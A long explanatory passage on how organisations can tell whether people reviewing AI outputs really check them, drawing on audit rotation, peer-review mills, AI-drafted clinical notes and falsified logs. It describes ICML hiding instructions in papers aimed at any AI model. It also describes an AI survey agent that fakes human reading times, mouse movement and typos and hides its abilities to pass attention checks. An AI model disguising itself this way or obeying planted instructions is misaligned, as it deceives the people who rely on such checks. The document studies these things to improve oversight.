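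The comparison is fair only if the items are similar before and after the swap, or if the differences between queues and months cancel, as they do here. The reviewers also need similar skill and training, because otherwise the gap may reflect A's inexperience rather than carelessness. Someone must confirm that the rejected items were faulty, since a stricter reviewer also rejects more sound outputs. Neither reviewer should know about the swap in advance, because A could start checking properly just before B arrives.

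### What happens when audit partners rotate

Audits of company accounts provide much more evidence on rotation. An audit firm assigns a partner to lead each client's audit, and many countries require a different partner to take over after a fixed period, even if the client keeps the same firm. In the United States the limit is five years.

In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied Chinese records of audit adjustments, which are changes that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. An adjustment is much like a reviewer's override of an AI output. They found that mandatory rotation improved audits in the years immediately before and after a change of partner. An outgoing partner who knows a colleague will soon inherit the file has a reason to leave it in good order.

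This helps investors, but it makes rotation less useful for measuring the quality of the outgoing partner's work. If the partner becomes more careful in the final year, comparing that year with the successor's first will understate what the partner missed earlier. An organisation that announces rotations should compare the successor's work with the predecessor's work from before the announcement.

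Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) studied restatements, in which US companies correct accounts they have already published. They identified changes of audit partner from names in companies' letters to the financial regulator, and found signs that new partners brought a useful fresh look. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used far more data and found little support for a fresh-look benefit. Their data came from confidential records held by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, and covered 17,903 annual audits of 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014.

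The two US studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a restatement has two dates. One is the year of the faulty accounts, when an auditor missed the error, and the other is the year the company announced the correction. Gipper and colleagues found that accounts that later needed correcting were about equally common in every year of a partner's term. But announcements were more common in the first two years after a rotation, as Laurion and colleagues had also found. The estimated announcement rate fell by half a percentage point for each year that a partner stayed, against an average of 5.9%.

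New partners therefore seem to help uncover old errors, but they seem no better at catching new ones. The announcements are more relevant for assessing a predecessor, although a company or its regulator may find an error without the new partner's help.

The choice of outcome only partly explains the difference between the US and China. Adjustments happen before publication, so studies of restatements don't count them. But if US partners also caught more errors after a rotation, fewer published accounts should have needed correcting later. Gipper and colleagues found no such drop. They suggest that strict oversight and the threat of lawsuits may keep American partners careful throughout a five-year term.

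Poor records explain some of the other disagreements. Litt and others (2014) found worse financial reporting after partner rotation in the US, but they had to assume that partners always changed after five years. In the PCAOB data, 1,467 of 3,852 partner changes (38%) came early, so many of the assumed dates were probably wrong. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), another team scanned 1.3 million company filings for disclosures of mandatory partner changes. Even after adding some from regulators' letters, they had only 171 changes over 17 years.

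### Who gets replaced, and when

Comparing auditors with their successors can also mislead if a company's problems cause the change of auditor. PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that, between 2005 and 2024, an average of 29% of companies with major restatements had changed auditors in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. New auditors may have exposed their predecessors' mistakes, but companies with troubled accounts may also be more likely to dismiss or lose an auditor.

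Gipper and colleagues found clear signs of such selection among individual partners. Partners were more likely to depart early around restatements and after severe findings by PCAOB inspectors, but only when no ordinary reason, such as retirement or promotion, explained the departure. Their successors took over unusually problematic audits, so any large number of faults they found would be weak evidence of how rotation works in general.

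Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) point out in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* that most earlier studies of how long a client keeps its audit firm compared different clients, although the question is how quality changes within one relationship. A client that has kept its auditor for 20 years may have accounts that are easier to audit. Studies of AI reviewers can address this problem by following the same queue through each handover and choosing the handover dates at random, or at least setting them before any problem appears.

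### Lost knowledge and a fresh look

In the PCAOB data, lead partners spent more hours on an audit in their first year, when they had to learn the client's business, and then steadily fewer. By the fifth year they spent about 15% fewer hours than in the third, but the share of accounts that later proved wrong did not rise. A reviewer whose review time falls over several years may also have become more efficient, so flagging reviewers for that fall alone would mean accusing careful people.

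PCAOB inspections test the partners' work more directly but less precisely. The PCAOB inspected only 1,560 of the audits and found serious deficiencies in 34% of those. The estimates are compatible with anything from a drop of about four percentage points in the deficiency rate to a rise of about nine between a partner's first and fifth years, so a moderate decline in care could have gone undetected.

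Bigger changes show both the benefit and the drawback of rotation. When a client moved to a different audit firm, the new firm was more likely to warn of weak financial controls in years when the accounts later proved wrong. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find deficiencies in the new firm's audits. When a lead partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager, companies announced more corrections of old accounts, and more of the newly audited accounts later needed correcting. Gipper and colleagues suggest that new teams notice old mistakes but overlook others because they don't know the client well.

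Audit firms preserve knowledge of the client by having the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one, especially at large clients. This weakens the comparison between the two partners, because the successor learns to see the accounts as the predecessor did. Personal ties may also weaken it. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors in China have raised doubts about whether rotation works.

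*Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* (Firth, Rui and Wu, 2012) studied Chinese audit partners who returned to a former client after the required break. These partners tended to treat the client more favourably than other partners did, judging by how often they issued an audit opinion with reservations. Partners who return may differ from those who don't, so the relationship may not be the cause. Still, an organisation with only two reviewers who alternate on the same queue should not assume that each provides a fresh look.

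Rotating reviewers is worthwhile if it removes rubber-stampers often enough to make up for the faults that newcomers miss. Suppose a reviewer handles 500 AI outputs a month, 3% of them (15) are faulty, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the faults. If a newcomer catches only 60% in the first month, each rotation lets three extra faults through. A reviewer who catches nothing lets through 12 more than a careful one every month, or 144 a year. Rotation then reduces total missed faults if more than one in 48 rotations leads the organisation to replace a rubber-stamper who would otherwise have stayed another year.

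### What to log for reviewers of AI

Back-checks avoid most of the disruption, because the regular reviewer stays on the queue. They should also be more precise for AI outputs than for pollution. Emissions may change before the second measurement, while a saved letter or contract summary stays the same. To use either method, an organisation needs to log more than the reviewers' decisions:

| What to log | Why it matters |
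|---|---|
| The exact output, the AI version and the evidence available at the time | The second reviewer can judge the same item on the same facts |
| Whether the item came from a random draw, a complaint or a flag | Only random draws show how common missed errors are in the whole queue |
| The second reviewer's decision, and whether they had seen the first | Agreement means little if the second reviewer knew the answer |
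| The specific fault, how serious it is and who settled any dispute | Separates missed errors from differences in strictness |
| The dates of each handover, and when the reviewers learned of it | Shows whether the outgoing reviewer became more careful at the end |
| Who assigned each reviewer, and their past work on the queue | Identifies returning reviewers and conflicts of interest |

With these entries, an organisation can tell whether a long run of approvals came from an accurate AI or a careless reviewer. It can test this directly by back-checking the approved outputs. If the reviewer's successor starts finding faults in the same queue, that is weaker evidence of carelessness, because the AI may have become worse in the meantime.

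The sampling rate determines how soon an organisation can judge one person. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, someone who reviews 500 items a month would have 300 back-checked decisions after three months, enough to tell a rubber-stamper from a careful reviewer in most cases. At a rate of 2%, reaching 300 would take two and a half years. A low rate can still give a useful estimate for a large team much sooner.

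Neither method finds errors that every reviewer misses, for instance because they all trust the same AI summary. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by taking their own samples instead of re-reading the auditors' reports. A back-checker of AI outputs should similarly start from the customer's file or the original contract.

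## Written reviews, patient charts and tick-box records

Back-checks take extra work, whereas comments, edits and ticked boxes already exist. For years, scientific journals and hospitals have searched such records for signs that nobody really checked.

### Repeated wording in peer reviews

María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, a professor of business management and marketing in Seville, noticed an odd sentence in a report by a journal's peer reviewer, who told the authors to cite two papers the reviewer had co-written. According to Chemistry World, she searched for the same sentence structure and found 85 very similar reports in 23 journals from the publisher MDPI. The reports shared phrases and typos, and in most of them the reviewers asked for citations to their own work. She could do this only because the journals published the reports with the reviewers' names.

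Oviedo García called such groups "review mills". *Trouble at t' (review) mill* (2025) lists some of their stock comments, which could apply to any paper, such as a complaint that the paper's title "is not impressive". In one case that the post links to review mills, a reviewer asked for information that was already in the article and for corrections to information that wasn't in it.

MDPI later removed some of these reports and asked new reviewers to assess articles that had too few left. In some cases, the new reviewer wanted substantial changes to a paper published years earlier. You would expect this if the first reviewer had not examined the paper, although careful reviewers often disagree too. By July 2025, 17 months after MDPI published its plan to deal with the problem, 46 of the 84 affected articles showed no sign of action.

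Close copies make up a small share of reviews. Labbé, Hubert and colleagues, in *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*, compared 148,159 reports and found that between 0.5% and 1.3%, depending on the source, were highly similar to another report. At IOP Publishing, software found that in nearly 2,500 of about half a million reports, more than 60% of the content closely matched other reviews, according to Information Today's *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews*. Day, in *Searching for Misconduct and Paper Mills in Peer Review Comments*, looked for text shared between reviewer accounts at 19 SAGE journals and found it in 357 of 62,974 accounts (about 0.6%). Day suspects that 47 of those accounts, which formed a cluster, were fake reviewers run by a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent papers.

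The results depend heavily on the search rule. Day's search for exact copies took less than a second and found 29 accounts, while one for similar wording took over nine hours and found 204. When Labbé and colleagues counted any report that shared a sequence of at least ten terms with another, ignoring common words, the share rose to between 8% and 12%. Many of those reviewers may just have favourite phrases. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022) warns that reviewers can have innocent reasons for sharing a template. Neither Day nor Labbé's team measured how many matching reports came from people who hadn't read the paper, so the false-positive rates of these searches are unknown.

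### Testing whether a comment fits its item

An organisation can adapt these searches to reviewers who comment on AI outputs:

1. Remove headings, quotations and any wording that the organisation requires.
2. Compare each comment with the reviewer's other comments. One common measure is cosine similarity, Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word *i* appears in each text. It is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Labbé and colleagues counted anything above 0.75 as highly similar.
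3. Compare the comment with the item. Note whether it mentions a particular passage, number or fact, and whether that detail is really there. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) measures a similar quality, which it calls "grounding".
4. Test whether the comment would fit other items. Show it to someone with the item it came from and four others from the same queue, and ask them to pick the right one.
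5. Repeat these steps for careful reviewers with similar work, and use their results to set the thresholds.

Someone who guesses in the fourth step will be right one time in five. With 20 comments, they would match nine or more by luck only about 1% of the time, so nine matches are good evidence that the comments contain something specific. The test is unfair if the items are nearly identical, as routine refunds often are.

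### AI-written reviews at machine-learning conferences

An AI model can write fresh, specific comments for every item, so a search for copied wording won't detect them. Machine-learning conferences have had to deal with this on a large scale.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as fully AI-generated. The conference let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, so it matters how often the software mistakes a human review polished with AI for a fully AI-generated one.

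Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, measured this with human reviews from 2017 or earlier and AI versions that they made themselves. The table shows the share that two commercial detectors labelled "AI" in the harder of their two tests:

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a person, without AI | 0% | 1.0% |
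| By a person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By AI, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By AI, from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Polishing alone can't explain Pangram's figure of 21%. Even if every other ICLR reviewer had used AI to polish their text, these error rates would reduce the estimate only to about 19%. But Pangram's error rate rose to around 20% when looser instructions let the AI add new content while polishing. Pangram also labels most reviews "AI" if a person identified the main points and an AI wrote them up, even though that person may have read the paper closely. The 21% is therefore a better estimate of how many reviews AI wrote than of how many papers went unread.

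Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, tried to detect whether the ideas in a review came from a person. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask several AI models to review the same paper, and choose three of their reviews that give it the same score as the review under test.
2. Use an AI model to split every review into separate claims, and keep the judgements, suggestions and questions.
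3. Turn each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the most similar claim in the AI reviews.
4. Combine these similarities with measures of writing style, and let a trained classifier decide whether the review is human, AI-polished or fully AI-generated.

The method works because AI models tend to raise the same points about a paper. Average similarity was typically about 0.73 for AI reviews and about 0.64 for human reviews, whether or not an AI had polished the human ones. In tests, the method mislabelled 0.66% of human reviews and fewer than 3.5% of polished ones as AI-generated. It correctly labelled 91% of AI reviews from models it had trained on, but only 67% of those from other models.

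Duarte and colleagues then ran their method and Pangram's on the same sample of ICLR 2026 reviews. Their method classified 5% as AI-generated, and Pangram's classified 24%. The true share is unknown. Saha and colleagues also tried comparing reviews with AI-written ones, and their versions of this approach misclassified at least 4% of polished reviews and 2% of human ones. They concluded that it was too unreliable for judging individual reviews.

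The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using AI. To detect violations, it hid instructions in the papers they received that told any AI model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

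The trap almost never flags an innocent reviewer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of even one false positive among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. But the trap caught only about 1.5% of those reviews, while 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted using AI. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts reviews and the other counts people who chose to respond. Still, the survey excluded everyone the conference had caught, so the trap must have missed many users. The trap works only if the reviewer uploads the paper and copies the AI's text without removing the phrases.

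To test whether the rules affected reviews, ICML also randomly assigned some willing reviewers either to the ban or to a policy that allowed AI for understanding papers and polishing text. The two groups gave almost identical scores to the same papers. Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment compares more AI use with less and doesn't show what would happen if an AI wrote every review. But it suggests that AI use by itself is weak evidence of a worse decision.

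Comment length has also become less informative. Emi found that AI-generated reviews were longer than human ones. Yu and colleagues observed falling comment counts in code review, but this decline would not appear if reviewers asked an AI to write their comments.

### AI drafts that doctors sign unedited

Many doctors now use AI software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor must check and sign. In a two-month trial at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used such a tool for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that of the 960 drafts with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unedited. Across all 960, they changed a median of 9% of the words.

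An unedited draft may be right. The doctors rated 356 drafts and reported no concerns about 68% of them, a far larger share than they left unedited. But 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. If doctors were just as likely to leave those drafts unedited as any others, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have gone into patients' records with a serious error and no edits. The real number could be much lower, because a doctor who notices a dangerous mistake will presumably fix it. Taylor and colleagues do not link the ratings to the edits, so the real number can't be worked out from their data.

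The ratings probably miss some errors too, since each doctor rated drafts of their own appointments. Omissions were the most common problem, and they are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues with AI-drafted patient messages, the researchers planted the errors, so doctors who sent a faulty draft unedited had certainly missed one, whereas in routine use an unedited draft may have been correct.

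The software company in the Davis trial measured editing with a formula equivalent to

share changed = (words added + deleted + substituted) / words in the final note

To count edits in general, software can look for the smallest number that turns the draft into the final text, known as the edit distance. It builds up the answer one word at a time. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first *i* words of the draft and the first *j* words of the final note, then

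d(i, j) = min[d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1, d(i − 1, j − 1) + m]

where *m* is 0 if the two latest words match and 1 if they don't. The three options correspond to deleting a word, adding one, and keeping or substituting one.

This number is a poor measure of how important the edits were. Changing "start aspirin" to "stop aspirin" in a 400-word note changes 0.25% of the words, but may be the most important correction made that day. Cutting a 600-word draft to 300 words gives a score of 100%, even if every remaining word came from the AI.

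The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. Part of that range reflects specialty, since the median was 34% for ear, nose and throat notes and 8% for family medicine. Doctors also edit for reasons unrelated to mistakes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that they rewrote text to suit the norms of their specialty, and that those who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal risk put more effort into editing. A doctor who rewrites every note for style would look more careful by this measure than one who fixes only the errors.

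### How software measures editing time

Time to signature is the time from when the draft is ready to when the doctor signs it. It is easy to calculate from an audit log, but it includes any time the doctor spent seeing other patients.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) used a narrower measure in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments. They timed each note from when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft until the signature, leaving out periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. By this measure, clinicians spent about as long on AI-assisted notes as on their other notes, with a median difference of ten seconds.

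The result doesn't show that they checked the AI's notes as thoroughly, because a clinician who reads the whole draft for two minutes and signs it unchanged may record almost no editing time. Kashiouris and colleagues also excluded notes with zero seconds of editing as implausible. That makes sense when studying workload, but anyone looking for rubber-stamping would need to keep those notes, since they could include drafts that clinicians signed without opening them for editing.

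In hospitals, clinicians often copy yesterday's note forward and update it, which can leave old information in the record. The study also found copied content in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others. Clinicians chose when to use the AI, so different kinds of cases may explain part of the gap. Even if the AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't prove that clinicians checked more, because an AI draft is new text and can be free of copied passages even if nobody read it.

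Copied text can still be correct, since a patient's allergies usually don't change from one day to the next. It is better to search for copied statements that conflict with newer data, such as a note that still lists a patient as on a ventilator two days after staff removed the ventilator.

### Suspicious numbers in trial data

Clinical trials collect the same measurements at many hospitals, so analysts can compare the numbers across sites. In central statistical monitoring, they look for sites whose data vary too little, repeat the same values too often or contain too many of certain final digits. People who invent data tend to choose plausible values near the average.

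If blood pressure readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 at honest sites and 8 at sites that invent them, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of honest sites would catch about 40% of fabricating sites with ten patients each and 99% of those with 30. But trials record many measurements, and an honest site that faces 20 unrelated tests at this threshold has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

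These tests can also flag innocent habits. A nurse who reads a dial by eye may round every reading to the nearest ten, so real measurements produce an unusual pattern of digits.

Stenning and colleagues tested a broader set of warning signs in TEMPER, a 2018 study of UK trials. Monitors visited 42 sites that had been flagged from central data, as well as matched unflagged sites. They found at least one new serious problem at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers excluded problems with asking patients to renew their consent, the figures were 86% and 60%. Serious problems were therefore somewhat more common at flagged sites, but most unflagged sites had them too, so the 88% figure alone would have overstated how well the flags worked.

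The same tests can look for reviewers of AI outputs whose scores or review times hardly vary.

### Drug alerts and second readings of scans

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe for a patient, hospital software often shows a warning, which the doctor can override. Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 such alerts in outpatient care in 2014. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate.

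The averages hide large differences between types of alert. Doctors overrode about 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function and 77% of those about allergies. The researchers judged 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. A manager looking only at override rates would have seen almost no difference between the two.

Hospitals can also measure dwell time, the number of seconds an alert stays on the screen before the doctor closes it. McDaniel and colleagues proposed this measure in 2016. A very short dwell time is good evidence that a doctor didn't read an unfamiliar alert, but a doctor who has seen the same warning many times may recognise it at a glance.

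In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme, a radiologist who compares a new scan with an older one also scores a colleague's report on the older scan. Reviewers usually record disagreement in only a few percent of cases. They can see the colleague's report, and recording a disagreement means criticising that colleague.

Blind re-reading finds much more disagreement than RADPEER records. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) asked three experienced radiologists to reinterpret CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. The radiologists' new readings had major discrepancies with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%. Some discrepancies concerned the recommended follow-up rather than missed findings, and RADPEER also covers easier scans. Even so, the gap is large enough that a low recorded disagreement rate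 is poor evidence that the original readings were right.

### Watching the checks themselves

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 3,563 drug administrations that required this check at a children's hospital. In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Another 6.5% had an incomplete check or none, and only 36, or 1%, had an independent check.

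A chart would show the same two signatures in almost all of these cases. Whether the second person checks independently matters because if two people each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if the second simply accepts what the first says, 20% do. In the study, administrations where nurses completed a required double-check did not have significantly fewer errors than those where they skipped it or left it incomplete. Few checks were skipped or incomplete, so a modest benefit remains possible.

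Levy and colleagues (2012) compared surgical checklists with what observers saw in 142 operations on children. Hospital records listed the part before the first incision as complete in every operation. The observers never saw a team carry out all 13 checks, and teams carried out four on average.

A tick or signature in a log is a person's claim to have done a check, and counting these claims can't show how often the checks took place. Requiring two reviewers to approve an item has the same weakness unless the software hides the first decision until the second reviewer has entered their own. The software can also replace a box marked "amount checked" with an empty field where the reviewer enters the amount from the customer's file. A back-checker can then compare the logged amount with the file.

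## How reviewers can game the measures

Reviewers game a measure when they change what the decision record shows without reviewing any better. They can easily fake most signs of care, and an organisation that makes one of those signs a target gives them a reason to.

Suppose a manager who distrusts a 99% approval rate tells reviewers to override 5% of outputs, and the AI is wrong 3% of the time. A reviewer who rejects every twentieth output unread meets the target. Of 1,000 outputs, they reject on average 1.5 of the 30 faulty ones and 48.5 of the 970 sound ones. They reject the same 5% share of each, so their discrimination is zero. Approving everything unread would let through only one or two more faulty outputs and block no sound ones.

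The quota also works against careful reviewers. Someone who catches 80% of faults and wrongly overrides 1% of sound outputs overrides about 34 outputs in 1,000, 16 short of the target. A perfect reviewer would have to override 20 sound outputs in every 1,000 to meet it.

Rechecking rejected items quickly identifies reviewers who override at random. About 71% of the careful reviewer's rejections are faulty outputs, compared with 3% of the random reviewer's. If a second reviewer rechecks ten rejections from each person, flagging anyone with three or fewer real faults would identify almost every random overrider, but also flag about 1% of careful reviewers. These figures assume that nobody pads their rejections to meet a quota.

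### What each sign costs to fake

| Sign of care | Cheap way to fake it | Cost to the reviewer | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Reject items at random | A click, and perhaps a made-up reason | Most of the rejected outputs are sound |
| Review time | Leave the item open | Almost nothing, if several items can be open at once | The times overlap or add up to more than the shift |
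| Comments | Reuse a template or ask an AI to write them | Seconds | Template comments fit other items equally well, but AI-written ones may not |
| Edits | Change a greeting or swap a synonym | Seconds | The edits never touch an amount, name or fact |
| Planted errors caught | Learn what they look like, or share a list | A glance at every item | The catch rate drops on errors that nobody has seen before |

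Overlapping review times are easy to find. If a reviewer clears 400 items in an eight-hour shift and each record shows three minutes, the times add up to 20 hours. Software can prevent overlaps by pausing the clock on one item when the reviewer opens another. Only 160 three-minute reviews then fit into the shift, but the reviewer can still spend the time on their phone. If reviewers know the minimum time, their records may bunch just above it, as the Gujarat auditors' readings bunched just below the pollution limit.

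Catch rates on planted errors are harder for one person to fake, but a group can do it easily if the organisation reuses the errors. Suppose 20 reviewers each receive five planted errors a month, drawn at random from a pool of 50. If they keep a shared list of these errors, it will cover about 87% of the pool after one month. A reviewer who looks only for items on the list would catch about 87% of planted errors, more than the careful reviewer's 80%.

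In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a tool that helps online workers identify which tasks are tests. It uses a browser plug-in and a shared server to pool information about the tasks. Workers who used it spent more time on the tests it identified but did not neglect their other tasks, so the overall quality of their work rose. Knowing which tasks are tests therefore doesn't always make people careless, but it does make their test results a poor guide to their ordinary work.

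Managers can leak tests too. According to AviationPros, a US government inspector confirmed in 2006 a former screening company employee's allegation that checkpoint managers at San Francisco airport received warnings when undercover testers came with fake bombs and weapons. Good test results would not have revealed the problem, since screeners who know about a test have good reason to pay attention.

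### Falsified logs and the records that exposed them

Reviewers can falsify timestamps, as some auditors at Deloitte Canada did. Auditors sign and date each document in an audit file when they prepare or review it. Deloitte's software let them choose the date until November 2016, when an update began taking it from the computer's clock. Some auditors then changed the clock. The *Settlement Agreement* between Deloitte and CPA Ontario, the province's accounting regulator, describes 930 backdated sign-offs in at least 39 audits. At least 35 accountants and students took part, including partners.

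An automatic check often prompted the backdating. The *Order* (2021) from CPAB, Canada's audit regulator, explains that staff ran a program to find missing sign-offs and inconsistencies, such as a reviewer who had signed before the preparer, and then told colleagues to fill the gaps with earlier dates. The program could not detect false dates that were consistent with each other.

A partner raised concerns about the backdating in February 2018. Event logs on the computers showed clock changes, but went back six months at most. Deloitte found most of the backdating by searching about 83,000 emails, which would have missed anyone who never wrote about it. CPA Ontario concludes that nobody can determine its full extent.

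The auditors said they were trying to record when they had done the work, and Deloitte accepted this. CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the dates the auditors chose were wrong. But a false date doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the document. The logs recorded only how long each clock was wrong, so they couldn't show how much work someone had done beforehand.

Deloitte's national office foresaw the clock-changing trick in 2016 but decided not to forbid it explicitly, partly for fear of spreading the idea. The firm blocked clock changes in March 2018 and later agreed to pay a $900,000 fine.

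Irish police recorded breath tests that never took place. Officers phoned in the number of drivers they had tested at each checkpoint, and a call handler entered it in the police database. The breathalysers also counted every test. Crowe Horwath's *Review of Matters Related to Mandatory Intoxicant Testing* (2017), commissioned by the police oversight body, compares the two records for June 2009 to April 2017. The database contained 3,498,400 tests and the devices had counted 2,040,179, so about 42% of the recorded tests were missing from the device counts. The true share was probably larger, because the device counts also included tests done away from checkpoints.

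Some of this was deliberate. Officers told Crowe Horwath that they felt pressure to report every checkpoint their superiors had authorised, even those that urgent calls had made impossible to carry out. The database required at least one breath test for every valid checkpoint, so officers who invented a checkpoint had to invent tests too. Until April 2016 it also had no option to mark a checkpoint as not carried out. Crowe Horwath saw no evidence that officers inflated the figures for overtime pay or promotion.

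Other errors were honest. Officers often guessed the number of tests, sometimes days later. One officer estimated about 20 tests after a shift, then counted the used mouthpieces and found 13. Officers also disagreed about what "stopped and controlled" meant in a database field, a term eventually defined on page 829 of a 913-page guide. A mismatch between two records therefore doesn't show that a particular person lied. But if careless counting were the only cause, some police divisions should have recorded fewer tests than their devices had counted, and none did.

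The device counts were available for years before anyone used them to check the database. An Garda Síochána (2017), the Irish police service, explained in a letter that problems in one region's data had led to a national examination. Since August 2017, the database has calculated the number of tests from the device readings, so no one has to guess it.

People can also fool software that measures activity. Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in May 2024 after reviewing allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to disclosures quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). The quoted wording doesn't show whether a second record exposed them. Devices and programs that imitate activity sell for between $4 and $40, according to Banking Dive, so stopping the review clock when the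 mouse is still makes faking only slightly more expensive.

### Passing the review to another AI

An AI agent can fake several signs of an attentive human at once. Online surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch people who aren't reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an agent given a fictional identity and a general prompt of about 500 words. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It also simulated reading times suited to its supposed education, moved the mouse like a person and typed its answers with mistakes and corrections. It usually declined tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such as writing code in Fortran.

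This shows that agents can pass the checks, but not how often people use them to do so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool.

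In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their AI-detection tests on 211 people in person. Of these people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven online platforms. If honest online respondents also fail 2.4% of the time, nearly two in five flags are false positives on the platform with the lowest failure rate, compared with fewer than one in 25 on the platform with the highest.

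The tests detected every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. One designer who knew the tests and could practise on them built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per survey when the survey paid $1. A survey-taker would lose money using it, but a reviewer has a salary to protect and uses the same software every day, so reviewers have more reason and more opportunity to learn what the software detects.

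Even without an agent that controls the screen, a reviewer can paste an output into a chatbot and copy its verdict back. Zhang and colleagues caution that their tests may not detect people who get this kind of help. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but with a rate this high, an organisation should probably expect reviewers to use chatbots.

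Relying on an AI classifier may be a sensible way to review if the catch rate holds. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, a reviewer who simply followed the classifier would have done far better than one who worked alone. Requiring people to read everything themselves could let more faults through.

The catch rate has to hold for errors the AI itself makes, though. A chatbot from the same model family as the AI may miss those errors, and a test with planted errors might not show this. The false-alarm rate has to hold too, and an update to the chatbot could suddenly change both rates.

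Secretly delegating reviews to a model also causes problems that a good catch rate doesn't fix. The organisation may already run the same model as an earlier check, and then the reviewer adds nothing. The reviewer may be sending confidential files to an outside company. If the law or a promise to customers requires a person to consider the evidence, a record naming a reviewer who didn't consider it is false, even if the decision was right.

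Delegating reviews to a model is acceptable if the organisation has agreed to it, tested the model on real errors and recorded which model did the work, and if no rule requires personal review. Otherwise the reviewer is gaming the record. If a model reviews better than people do, the organisation can use it openly and give its reviewers the cases the model handles badly.

### Making gaming harder

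Random back-checks are hard to game because the reviewer can't tell which decisions someone will re-examine. Suppose a reviewer handles 500 items a month, the AI is wrong 3% of the time, and a second reviewer back-checks 2% of decisions and recognises every fault. Someone who approves everything unread lets through 180 faults a year, and the back-checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one. But they also have a 52% chance of finding at least one from a careful reviewer who misses 36 faults a year, so a single missed fault is weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

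Each planted error should appear only once, and should preferably be one of the AI's own past mistakes. A shared list of old planted errors is then useless to reviewers, unless the new errors follow a pattern. Using each error only once exhausts the supply quickly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes one solution from earlier research, in which software makes new test items by altering past data and people audit the alterations. Automation isn't a complete defence, since Checco and colleagues found that their attack still worked against various kinds of automatically generated tests. Sending some ordinary items to several reviewers also helps, because reviewers then can't assume that a repeated item is a test.

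Comparing separate records worked in Ireland because the breathalysers counted tests regardless of what the officers reported. For AI outputs, the organisation can take timestamps from a central server and compare the approval log with the document system's log. If a reviewer confirms 200 refund amounts but opens only three customer files, the difference needs explaining, though the reviewer may have used another screen or a printed copy. Both logs also need to go back further than Deloitte's event logs did.

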